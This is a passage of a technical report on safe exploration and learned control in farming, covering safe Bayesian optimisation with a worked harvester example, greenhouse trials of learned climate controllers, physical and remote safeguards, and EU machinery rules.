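$$\mu_n(a) = \mathbf{k}^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad s_n(a)^2 = k(a,a) - \mathbf{k}^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

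The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of tested settings, the vector $\mathbf{k}$ holds those between $a$ and each tested setting, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. The uncertainty $s_n$ is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them.

The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, from 2015. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to several limits at once. In the version they use on robots, each trial has three steps:

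1. The program works out the safe set, which contains the original safe settings $S_0$ and every setting whose pessimistic margin is at least zero:

$$S_n = S_0 \cup \big\{a : \mu_n(a) - \sqrt{\beta}\, s_n(a) \ge 0\big\}.$$

2. Within this set, it considers the settings that could turn out to be the best and those whose test could enlarge the set. It picks the one with the most uncertain result.
3. The machine runs with that setting, and the program adds the measurement to its data.

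The multiplier $\sqrt{\beta}$ sets how pessimistic the program is. If there are several limits, a setting has to pass the test for each.

### Raising a harvester's speed in three trials

Suppose a combine harvester works at 5 km/h and the farmer will accept a grain loss of at most 2%. Driving faster saves time, but forward speed determines how much material enters the machine, as Penn State Extension's *Combine adjustments to minimize corn harvest losses* explains. Beyond some speed, the harvester can't separate all the grain from the straw.

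The margin is 2% minus the measured loss. Let $\kappa$ be 1 percentage point, $\ell$ 2 km/h, $\sigma$ 0.1 points and $\sqrt{\beta}$ 2. The program considers speeds of 5 km/h and above, in steps of 0.1. In the first trial, at 5 km/h, the loss is 1.0%, so the margin is 1.0. With only one measurement, the formulas reduce to

$$\mu(v) = \frac{k}{1.01}, \qquad s(v)^2 = 1 - \frac{k^2}{1.01}, \qquad k = e^{-(v-5)^2/8}.$$

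At 5.9 km/h, the predicted margin is 0.895 and the standard deviation 0.4375, so the pessimistic margin is $0.895 - 0.875 = 0.02$. At 6.0 km/h it is −0.08. The program therefore allows 5.9 km/h but not 6.0. If the next two measurements are as follows, the trials proceed like this:

| Trial | Speed tested (km/h) | Measured loss | Fastest speed allowed next (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 5.9 |
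| 2 | 5.9 | 1.2% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 1.6% | 6.9 |

The steps shrink as the loss approaches the limit. After the third trial, the model's best estimate is that the loss will reach 2% at about 7.7 km/h, but the program still limits the speed to 6.9 km/h.

The result depends heavily on the length scale $\ell$, which the operator has to choose before the first test. With $\ell$ at 4 km/h instead of 2, the program would jump from 5 to 6.8 km/h. If the sieves overload at 6.5 km/h and the loss rises sharply, that first jump would exceed the limit. The more cautious program would also exceed it, but only in its third trial.

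### What the guarantee assumes

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every test in the whole series is safe. The proof requires a safe starting setting, measurement errors of a known typical size, and a true margin curve that isn't too rough for the chosen kernel. It also requires the multiplier

$$\sqrt{\beta_n} = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_{n-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

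$B$ is an upper bound on the curve's roughness, measured by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. $\gamma_{n-1}$ is the most information that the earlier measurements could provide about the curve. In the harvester example, with $B = 1.5$ and $\delta = 1\%$, the multiplier after the first trial is 2.6 instead of 2, and the next test would be at 5.7 km/h.

The original SafeOpt also uses a bound $L$ on how fast the margin can change. It allows a new setting $a'$ if some setting $a$ in the current safe set has a pessimistic margin of at least $L\,|a-a'|$.

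In practice, the guarantee often doesn't apply. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that every earlier implementation they know of replaces the formula with a rule of thumb, usually a multiplier of 2. They also argue that engineers currently have no way to derive a reliable $B$ from what they know about a machine.

The fuller study behind that summary, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), measured the consequences by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on one simulated curve with each of three multipliers:

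| Multiplier | Runs that broke the limit |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula, with $B$ at a quarter of its true value | 1,338 |
| Formula, with the correct $B$ | 0 |

The formula was meant to keep failures below 1%, but the wrong $B$ produced more than 13 times that limit. However, the curve was a hard case, with a roughness of 10, compared with about 1.1 for the curve fitted to the three harvester measurements. A multiplier of 2 would probably fail less often on a harvester, but three measurements can't rule out a sharp rise between or beyond them.

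Choosing a very large $B$ to be safe can leave the program stuck at its starting point. *PACSBO* (2024) therefore estimates the roughness from the data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a proof of safety for an algorithm that does so. These methods still need initial measurements taken at safe settings.

Fiedler and colleagues prefer to rely on two quantities that an engineer can interpret, the largest measurement error $E$ and the steepest possible slope $L$. Their algorithm, LoSBO, allows a setting $a'$ after a measured margin $y$ at $a$ if

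$$y - E - L\,|a-a'| \ge 0.$$

If the harvester's loss can't rise by more than 1 percentage point per km/h and no measurement is wrong by more than 0.2 points, the first trial allows speeds up to $5 + (1.0-0.2)/1 = 5.8$ km/h. The Gaussian process is still used to choose which permitted speed to test, but if both bounds are correct, every test is certain to be safe even if its predictions are wrong. An overloaded sieve could make loss rise faster than the slope bound allows, so the engineer has to know about that risk in advance.

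### Tests on a flying robot

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), by Berkenkamp and colleagues, describes itself as the first use of safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot. The study tuned two settings of the controller that moves a small four-rotor drone. The drone had to move one metre within a five-second test, and the program could reject settings that performed too poorly.

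In 30 trials with a simple controller, the program found a much better setting and never tested an unsafe one. If the trials were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. The flights also lacked the full guarantee because the program used a fixed multiplier of 2.

With a more complex controller, the drone crashed. In the first experiment, the program had limited a score that combined position error with the drone's speed, tilt, rotation and commands. This time it limited only the tracking error. Settings that made the drone react very quickly kept that error low, but they also amplified sensor noise until the drone became unstable. Berkenkamp and colleagues then limited the drone's rate of rotation to 0.5 radians per second, and the program stopped expanding its range of settings before it reached the dangerous ones. A harvester program that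 limited only grain loss could fail in the same way, by choosing a speed at which little grain is lost but the machine vibrates until it breaks.

In the last experiment, the drone flew in circles. The program used what it had learned at 1 metre per second to find safe settings at higher speeds, and reached 1.8 metres per second without breaking its limits. This drone test is the most similar to the harvester example, although overhead cameras can track an indoor drone far more precisely than sensors can measure a machine in a field.

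### Farm uses in 2025 and 2026

No known farm trial from 2025 or 2026 used the safe variant on a harvester, irrigation system or greenhouse. The closest work is simulated. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) plans the daily temperature, irrigation, lighting and carbon dioxide in a vertical farm, where crops grow indoors in stacked layers. Its method searches for the cheapest plan that reaches a target yield with a chosen probability. The aim is to protect the grower from missing a delivery rather than to keep every trial harmless.

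Liu, Choi and Liu used ordinary Bayesian optimisation to tune about a dozen settings for a simulated greenhouse in a competition, and came second among 46 teams. The final simulator allowed 200 runs. In a real greenhouse, 200 crops of about 37 days each would take 20 years, and the method had no safeguard against trying harmful settings. The best night heating temperatures it found in the four simulators ranged from 3 to 10 °C. Heating switches on only when the air falls to this temperature, so the crop may have stayed warmer. On a cold night, however, a safe version of the method with the 10 °C minimum used in the lettuce study would have rejected most of these settings.

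Commercial harvesters already adjust their own settings within limits. According to *Precision Agriculture Digital Digest* (2025), John Deere's Harvest Settings Automation lets the operator set acceptable levels of grain loss, broken grain and foreign material, then changes the rotor speed, fan speed and three other settings. A simple feedback rule could also do this, so the product isn't evidence that farms use safe Bayesian optimisation.

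Growers also test settings by hand. The Canola Council advises them to make one adjustment at a time and measure losses again before making the next. In New Zealand, FAR's *Measuring Harvest Loss in New Zealand 2025 Season* (2025) reports 179 loss tests with 47 growers, an average of nearly four each, so the three trials in the worked example are a realistic number. Safe Bayesian optimisation would also predict which adjustment is safe to try, which matters most when settings interact.

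### Where the method fails on a farm

The basic method assumes that the same setting always has the same margin, apart from measurement error. Damp straw is harder to thresh than dry straw, so a speed that passed in the morning may fail in the evening. Berkenkamp and colleagues handle such conditions, which they call contexts, by multiplying two kernels:

$$k\big((a,z),(a',z')\big) = k_a(a,a')\,k_z(z,z').$$

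A measurement is then most informative about similar settings in similar conditions. Let $z$ be the crop's moisture, with a length scale of 3 percentage points. After the first harvester trial, the program would classify even the original 5 km/h as safe only while the moisture stayed within about 1.4 points of its value during the test. Beyond that, the safe set would be empty unless the farmer provided a safe speed for those conditions, so the program should stop and prompt the farmer for one. Contexts also can't account for a change that no sensor measures, such as a soft patch of soil.

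Adding settings makes the search much harder. Suppose each setting has a range of three length scales. With the values from the worked example, the first trial makes at most 31% of the range safe to test when there is one setting, but only about 0.04% of all combinations when there are five. SafeOpt also works through a list of candidate combinations, which has 3.2 million entries if each of five settings has 20 values. Fiedler and colleagues offer a version of LoSBO that needs no such list, which reduces the computation but does not increase the share of combinations that each trial makes safe to test.

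A setting can also need both an upper and a lower limit. K-State Agronomy's *Harvest efficiency* notes that a fan running too fast blows kernels out of the harvester, while one running too slowly leaves trash in the grain. The program can apply both limits, but the safe range between them may be narrow and may shift as forward speed changes.

Sometimes a range of unsafe settings separates the best setting from those known to be safe. A sprayer boom might bounce badly at 7 km/h, where the bumps in the field match its natural frequency, but run steadily at 5 and 10. SafeOpt starts at 5 and expands only through settings it can predict to be safe, so it would probably never reach 10. *GoSafe* (2021) can get past the unsafe range because it uses the state of the machine as well as the settings, and can switch to a backup controller during a test. This works only if the backup can intervene before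 damage occurs.

Harm that appears weeks later is the most serious problem. Suppose the program raises a herbicide dose by 5% a day, each time on fresh ground, and leaf damage takes two weeks to show. After 14 increases, the dose would have almost doubled ($1.05^{14} \approx 1.98$), and every test would have looked safe. Waiting two weeks after each test would prevent this, but a ten-week season would then allow only five tests. The grower could instead have the safety filter cap the dose.

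### Small test plots

A grower can limit the cost of a wrong prediction by testing on a small part of the field. If a test covers a fraction $f$ of a field and destroys a share $q$ of the crop there, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = f\,q\,V,$$

where $V$ is the value of the whole crop.

The *Harvester Guide* from Australia's Grains Research and Development Corporation (GRDC) gives an example for barley, using a harvester with a 12-metre front that costs $700 an hour to run. Raising its speed from 5 to 6 km/h and cutting grain loss from 2.5% to 1% is worth an extra $37,460 over 1,000 hectares. The higher speed saves about 28 hours, worth $19,400, so the remaining $18,000 must come from the extra 1.5% of grain, which implies a crop worth about $1,200 a hectare.

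In a 100-hectare field with a crop worth $120,000, a 1% test plot is one hectare. If a herbicide setting kills the whole crop on that plot, the grower loses $1,200. Using the same setting across the field would lose all $120,000. A harvester setting that drops 10% of the grain instead of 1% costs an extra $108 on the plot, compared with $10,800 on the whole field.

The risk accumulates over repeated tests. Suppose ten tests are run on separate plots, each covering 1% of the field, and each test has a 5% chance of killing the crop there. The expected loss is 0.5% of the field's crop, or $600, and the chance of losing at least one plot is 40%.

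Small plots also give noisy results, because soil and pests vary across a field. *Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design* (2023) describes how plant biologists test several growing conditions in parallel and repeat each one, because plants grow slowly and vary a lot. Its algorithms balance testing more conditions against repeating each one more often. The paper applies them to the acidity and ammonium level of a growing medium, to increase leaf area and reduce tipburn, a browning of the leaf edges.

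Suppose yields vary between plots with a standard deviation of 10%. With four plots for the new setting and four for the old, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 7%. A trial of that size could detect a 30% drop in yield but could not reliably detect a 3% improvement. Reducing the standard error to 1.5% would take 89 plots for each setting. If each plot were a strip 100 metres long and 12 wide, the new setting would cover almost 11 hectares. A grower could therefore use a few plots to look for severe damage first, then test the remaining settings on a larger area.

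Test plots limit the loss only if the harm stays inside them. Spray can drift onto neighbouring rows, and rain can carry nitrate into groundwater. A setting that breaks the harvester will break it on a test plot too. In a greenhouse, the plants share the same air, so a temperature test exposes the whole crop unless the grower has separate compartments.

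## Trials on real farms and the safeguards around them

A greenhouse with separate compartments lets a grower try a learned controller on one part of the crop. Researchers at Wageningen in the Netherlands did this with cucumbers in 2023, and other teams have run trials in working greenhouses in China and Canada. Most of the trial and error took place in simulators beforehand, so the results are better evidence about how trained controllers perform than about safe exploration.

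### Cucumbers in three compartments

Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues (2025), in *AGROS*, compared three ways of controlling a cucumber greenhouse, each in an identical compartment of 96 square metres. The trial ran from planting on 11 January 2023 to the last harvest on 11 May. Expert growers directed one compartment, a digital twin ran another, and a reinforcement learning controller ran the third. The digital twin simulated the greenhouse and crop, updated the simulation with measurements, and chose the settings with the best predicted outcome.

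The learned controller set the heating temperature, lamps, carbon dioxide and screens. It didn't control irrigation or decide which young fruits to remove. It had learned entirely in a simulator, over millions of attempts, and didn't explore on site. For the first three weeks, its compartment used settings copied from the growers, and the policy took over once the first fruits had set. The policy was therefore not in control for half of the six weeks that Dieleman and colleagues consider crucial for the plants' development. Their final report doesn't include the number of manual overrides, so it is unclear how often, if ever, staff corrected the policy.

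The crop stayed healthy and produced well. The growers had the highest costs but also the highest net profit, followed by the learned controller and then the digital twin. The growers harvested 119.5 cucumbers per square metre, 27% more than the 94 in their plan, although the report's summary calls the two numbers a close match.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of climate control, because the growers could also adjust irrigation and pruning, whereas a preset pruning plan limited the learned controller's yield. Each method had only one compartment and one crop, so a small difference in leakage or plant health could have changed the ranking. Only the climate equipment was fully autonomous, although Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS validation trial confirms the feasibility of autonomous control in greenhouses* calls this one of the first times that reinforcement learning controlled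 a greenhouse fully autonomously.

### How a wrong assumption kept the lamps on

The policy's use of the lamps depended on how much extra fruit its simulator predicted from extra light. Growers measure this as light-use efficiency, the grams of cucumber harvested per mole (a fixed number of light particles) of light from the sun and lamps together. Dieleman, Elings and colleagues report in *Autonomous greenhouse climate and crop control in high wire cucumber* that the lamps used 0.11 kilowatt-hours per mole. At the trial's prices, a mole of lamp light cost 3.3 cents off-peak and 4.4 cents at peak times.

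Cucumbers were worth €1.73 a kilogram, so at an efficiency of $\eta$ grams per mole, a mole of light produced fruit worth $0.173\,\eta$ cents. The lamps therefore paid for themselves above 19.3 grams per mole off-peak and above 25.7 at peak times.

| Light-use efficiency (g per mole) | Value of fruit (cents per mole) | Gain off-peak | Gain at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (assumed by the digital twin) | 3.6 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
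| 22.2 (measured under the learned controller) | 3.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 25 (assumed by the growers) | 4.3 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

The simulator assumed a high efficiency, so the policy learned to run the lamps for many hours, much as the growers did. The growers' crop reached 24.5 grams of fruit per mole of light, but the policy's reached only 22.2. At that efficiency, each euro spent on peak-time light returned about 86 cents. This estimate is rough because 22.2 is an average over all the light, and an extra mole from the lamps may have added more or less fruit.

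The policy couldn't detect the mistake because it received only weather data and climate readings. Dieleman and colleagues call the lack of information about the plants a major limitation. A safety filter wouldn't have caught the mistake either, because an unprofitable hour of lighting doesn't break a temperature limit.

The policy may also have contributed to efficiency being lower than assumed. Temperatures varied more from day to day in both automated compartments than in the growers', and Dieleman and colleagues suggest that this may explain the lower efficiency. If so, the simulator overestimated how well cucumbers tolerate such changes, and a steadier policy might have come closer to the assumed efficiency.

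### Tomatoes and a genetic algorithm

*iGrow* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes greenhouse control as a Markov decision process, but the controller used in its real greenhouses didn't use reinforcement learning. In the simulator, a genetic algorithm had earned more than soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method. A genetic algorithm keeps a set of complete plans for the season, scores each one in the simulator, and makes altered copies of the best.

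The controller set temperature, carbon dioxide, lighting and irrigation. During the season, the program repeatedly adjusted its neural-network simulator to new readings from the greenhouses and then searched for a better plan. It made random changes only in the simulator, but a harmful plan could still reach the crop if the simulator's prediction for it was too favorable. Cao and colleagues don't describe rules for manual override or say how often staff intervened.

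The main pilot ran from March to July 2020 in Liaoyang, in north-eastern China. The algorithm managed seven greenhouses and planting experts managed two. Average yield was 10.15% higher under the algorithm, and net profit per greenhouse was 92.70% higher, at €2,888 compared with €1,499. Profit differed much more than yield because revenue was 28% higher while total costs were almost the same. The algorithm used more than three times as much energy, but the energy bill was still only about €50 per greenhouse, compared with €14 under the experts. In a heated Dutch greenhouse, the same proportional increase could eliminate the profit.

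The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The gains in yield (10.15%) and price (10.63%) would raise revenue by 22%, not 28%. With costs unchanged, a 22% rise would increase net profit by about 73%. Two greenhouses are also too few to show how much results vary among experts, and Cao and colleagues don't say how they chose which greenhouses the algorithm would manage. In their earlier pilot, two greenhouses managed by the algorithm each earned about €500 more than one managed by experts. The same team ran both pilots, and no independent group appears to have repeated them.

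### A company's trials in Ontario

Great Lakes Greenhouses, a large Canadian cucumber grower, tested software from Koidra in a commercial greenhouse. *Energy Efficient Autonomous Greenhouse*, a project brief from Ontario's electricity system operator (IESO), gives the total cost as $1,067,400. The results come from *Energy-efficient AI-powered Autonomous Greenhouses* (Tran, 2025). Tran works for Koidra, so these are the developer's own claims.

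| Trial | Controller | Growers' zone (kg/m²) | Software's zone (kg/m²) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubergines, April to October 2022 | Rules written with experts | 17.06 | 21.93 | +28.5% |
| Mini-cucumbers, July to October 2022 | Reinforcement learning | 13.7 | 15.9 | +16.1% |
| Mini-cucumbers, winter 2024–25 | Reinforcement learning | 8.69 | 7.55 | −13% |

The learning controller began by imitating the expert rules. It then used greenhouse data to refine its predictions and actions, and updated the climate settings every five minutes. Tran doesn't say whether the controller ever tried an uncertain action to learn from it, so the trials can't be counted as evidence that exploration on a real crop is safe.

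The project's plan called for a manual override, live monitoring and a mode in which the software only recommends settings. Koidra also built growers' rules into the policy to keep its actions within biological and physical limits. Staff controlled the lighting in both 2022 trials, but the software at first planned the climate around its own lighting schedule, which differed from theirs. The developers then changed the software to detect settings that someone else controlled. Tran doesn't report how often growers used the override.

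Only the 2022 cucumber trial compares a learned controller with growers over the same dates, and its 16.1% gain comes from one pair of zones. The expert rules produced a larger gain without learning, though with a different crop and greenhouse. Some of the cucumber gain may therefore have come from the growers' knowledge built into the software. HortiDaily's *Streamlining data to boost energy efficiency and yield* reports a 19.6% gain from a four-month cucumber trial at the same company in 2022, which doesn't match Tran's figure.

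In the winter trial, the software's crop started about three weeks after the growers' crop and received 33% less light. Tran calculates that it yielded 29% more per unit of light. This comparison assumes that yield falls in proportion to light. If each 1% loss of light reduced yield by only 0.7%, the growers' crop would be expected to yield 6.6 kilograms per square metre in the darker period. The software's crop yielded 7.55, which would be 15% better. If the reduction were 0.35%, the software would have no advantage.

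An independent verification report instead compared yield with the electricity used by the lamps, and found that the software produced about 17% less fruit per mole of lamp light than the growers did. Tran reasonably objects that this method ignores the extra sunlight on the growers' crop. Neither calculation can correct for the different planting dates.

The heating result has a similar weakness. While both crops were growing, the software's zone used 21% less heating energy at nearly the same temperature. The verification report questioned this comparison because the plants were at different stages, and Tran replies that the similar temperatures resolve the objection. But the growers' plants were three weeks older and probably larger. Larger plants evaporate more water, which takes up heat and often requires extra ventilation to remove the moisture. Some of the saving could therefore be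 due to the software's crop being younger.

Tran's report is also inconsistent. Its list of results gives a 31.9% gain in light-adjusted yield and a 24.7% heating saving, but its detailed analysis gives 29.4% and 21.1%. Dunsky's *Evaluation of the Grid Innovation Fund (GIF)* (2025), an outside review of five projects from the same funding programme, does not cover this one.

### A lamp controller that learns on its own chip

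In *A TinyML Reinforcement Learning Approach for Energy-Efficient Light Control*, Salem, Cuevas Perez and Rabia (2025) let a controller explore on physical equipment. A cheap microcontroller adjusted a small LED in a transparent test chamber and read the brightness from a light sensor. It divided the readings into 64 states and learned to reach 13 target levels, with ten runs for each. It used epsilon-greedy exploration, starting with half its actions random and then reducing that share.

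The program stored a value for every combination of state and action in a table. After each action, it moved the value for that state and action a tenth of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, the same sum used earlier for learning from records. The reward was +1 if the reading reached the target and −1 otherwise. If all the values start at zero, the first action's value becomes 0.1 if the reading reaches the target and −0.1 if it doesn't. The table fits on a small chip because there are few states. Adding temperature and humidity at the same resolution would bring the number of states to $64^3$, or 262,144.

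The chip needed no safety filter because the chamber held no crop and a wrong action only made a small LED briefly too bright or too dim. A brief mistake with full-size lamps would also do little harm, because plants respond to the total light over a day, but a fault that left the lamps on every night could cause more damage.

The risk was low, but the results are less clear. The typical run took about 3,300 steps and less than 75 milliseconds, or at most about 23 microseconds a step. Light sensors of this type usually take milliseconds to respond, so either the times are wrong or most steps used old readings. Salem and colleagues also report that the learned controller used 1 watt, compared with 3 watts for an ordinary feedback controller. A lamp needs the same power to produce the same light whichever controller sets it, so the difference suggests that the tests used different light levels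 or room lighting.

### Field machines trained in advance

No published trial appears to have involved a tractor, harvester or sprayer exploring with reinforcement learning during ordinary farm work. Commercial autonomous machines use machine learning mainly to recognise what is around them. John Deere's See & Spray sprayers, for example, use cameras and a neural network to find weeds, then open the nozzles above them. Engineers train such networks on labelled images before the machines reach the farm, and the weights stay fixed as the sprayer moves from plant to plant.

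A manufacturer can later collect more images, retrain the network and send out an update. This differs from exploration because engineers can test the new version before any farm uses it, and the version that passes is the one that runs in the field. A fixed network can still make serious mistakes, and an update can spread the same mistake to every machine.

A tractor that kept learning in the field could change after every test. If a thousand tractors each learned on a different farm, the manufacturer would have a thousand different policies to check. The manufacturer could instead collect data from all of them, train one new policy at headquarters and test that policy before release. The tractors would then benefit from field experience without changing their behaviour in the field. The manufacturer could also choose which unusual actions to try and run them at a test site.

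The sprayer rate controllers and self-adjusting harvesters described earlier are also different, because they can adapt to the field using fixed rules, without learning new behavior.

### Safeguards outside the learning software

A learner may behave unpredictably while it explores, so a farm machine needs safeguards that the learner can't change or switch off. These safeguards should also use separate sensors and power where possible. Suppose a safety filter misses one dangerous action in 100 and a separate backup misses one in 100 of those. If the failures are independent, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets through. But if a tenth of the filter's failures come from a dirty camera that also makes the backup fail, about one in 900 gets through.

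An emergency stop should have its own circuit, so that it still works if the software stops responding. On a sprayer, it can close the nozzles and stop the wheels. In a greenhouse, it should disconnect the learner and leave an ordinary thermostat controlling the heating. If it switched off all the equipment on the −5 °C night described earlier, the air inside would cool to freezing in just under two hours with the vents shut.

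Physical limits work even when every sensor fails. The bar and bucket wheels on the balancing loader were protection of this kind. On a sprayer, the flow through a nozzle rises with the square root of the pressure:

$$q = q_0\sqrt{p/p_0},$$

where $q_0$ is the normal flow and $p_0$ the normal pressure. A relief valve that holds the pressure to 1.44 times its normal value therefore limits the flow to 1.2 times normal. If the normal dose is 150 litres per hectare at 8 km/h, the most the nozzles can deliver at that speed is 180.

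The dose can still reach 360 litres per hectare if the machine slows to 4 km/h. A separate switch that closes the nozzles below 6 km/h would limit it to 240. The tank also limits the damage, because it holds 3,000 litres, the normal amount for 20 hectares, and the controller can't spray more than that until a person refills the tank.

A mechanical speed limit helps too, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives sensors and people more time to react.

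A remote supervisor can notice problems that the machine's designers didn't foresee, but reacts too slowly to prevent most collisions. If the video delay, the person's reaction and the return signal take two seconds in total, a tractor moving at 12 km/h on wet, level grass would travel about 8.6 metres before it stopped. An onboard system with a delay of 0.24 seconds could stop it in 2.7 metres. Watching several machines adds to the supervisor's delay. If one person watches ten machines in turn for six seconds each, a tractor at that speed can travel nearly 200 metres between checks.

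The machine also needs a plan for a lost connection. Often, the supervisor's computer sends a short message every second, and the machine stops when the messages cease. If 1% of messages are lost at random and the machine stops after one missing message, it will stop about every 100 seconds. If it waits for three missing messages in a row, false stops occur about once in 280 hours, but the tractor may travel 10 metres while it waits. In practice, hills and trees block many messages in a row, so false stops would be more frequent.

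If new commands stop arriving at a greenhouse, keeping the last one can be more dangerous than having none, because vent settings for a warm afternoon could chill the crop after dark. Each remote setting should therefore expire after a short time, perhaps 15 minutes, and control should return to the grower's own schedule. The Ontario project already had a local system for such a fallback, because Koidra's software changed the settings on the existing climate computer, which operated the vents and heaters.

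Controllers also need safeguards against faulty sensors. During the Ontario trials, disconnected sensors reported abnormally low leaf temperatures. A controller acting on such readings might overheat the crop, so Tran describes filters that detect and ignore them. If too many readings are missing, the controller should hand over to the local system, because it can no longer measure the effect of its actions.

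Developers can also increase a controller's authority in stages. It might first recommend settings for a grower to approve, which could also provide the feedback for learning described earlier. It could then control one piece of equipment within narrow limits, and later the whole greenhouse. Recommendations carry little risk, but developers can't see what would have happened if the grower had accepted the rejected ones, so the controller's first independent actions are still a test.

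A developer can release new software to a few machines in a fleet first. Suppose a fault affects one machine in 100 each day. If 1,000 machines receive the software at once, about ten will have the fault on the first day. If only ten receive it, the fault has a 95% chance of appearing within 30 days, with about three failures expected in that time. But a fault that occurs only at harvest won't appear during a month in spring, so the early machines should work through all the conditions that the others will meet.

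### European machinery law

Many of these safeguards are becoming legal requirements in Europe, mainly through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. As corrected in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006.

The regulation covers harvesters, field robots and machinery installed in buildings. It excludes agricultural tractors that fall under a separate law but covers machinery mounted on them, so an autonomous tractor and the sprayer it carries can be subject to different rules. Machines designed for temporary research in laboratories are exempt, but a prototype working on a farm may not qualify. Someone who builds a machine for their own use counts as its manufacturer.

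The European Union defines a safety component as a part, including software, that is sold separately, serves a safety function, and would endanger people if it failed. An obstacle detector sold as an add-on for a robot could meet this definition. Software that only keeps lettuce from freezing normally wouldn't, because its failure would endanger the crop rather than a person.

The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess. One is safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning, and another is machines with such systems built in. "Self-evolving" clearly describes an obstacle detector that continues to learn after sale, but it is less clear whether it also describes a network with fixed weights. A controller that learns only how to save fuel would not need this assessment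 unless it also performed a safety function.

Annex III, which contains the technical safety requirements, also has rules on learning. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in advance, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. This makes safety during learning a legal requirement, mainly to protect people. The regulation also aims to protect animals, property and the environment where appropriate, but it doesn't set a permitted level of crop loss.

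*The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the European farm machinery industry association CEMA, summarises the rules for autonomous mobile machines. The machine must travel safely within a defined area, using physical borders or obstacle detection. It may have a supervisor who receives information and alerts and can stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. If its behaviour is self-evolving, the manufacturer's risk assessment must consider how that behaviour may develop.

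A farmer who adds a learning controller to an existing machine may also have to consider the rules on substantial modification. These apply when someone changes a machine, including its software, in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Under this definition, changes that a controller makes through learning aren't substantial modifications if the manufacturer planned for them.

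### The 2026 changes and ISO 18497

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, by moving machinery from the Act's full rules for high-risk products to sector-specific rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

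According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission has to add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to Annex III, including those on quality management, record keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The final wording for machines that learn therefore depends on what the Commission adopts.

The 2026 law also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component to systems that their providers intend to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This excludes a system whose only purpose is to improve performance, save labour or add convenience, even if it is part of a regulated machine. A system intended to protect a crop from frost might qualify, because crops are property, but one intended only to raise yield would not. The provider's stated purpose therefore matters, even though a yield controller can also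 freeze a crop by opening the vents.

ISO 18497, an international standard for automated farm machinery, gives more practical guidance. The four parts of its 2024 edition cover general design principles, obstacle protection, operating zones, and testing. A manufacturer can use it to design and check a robot's obstacle detection and working-area boundaries. The standard deals mainly with hazards to people around the machine, so a developer has to set separate limits on chemical doses, greenhouse temperatures, and crop losses.
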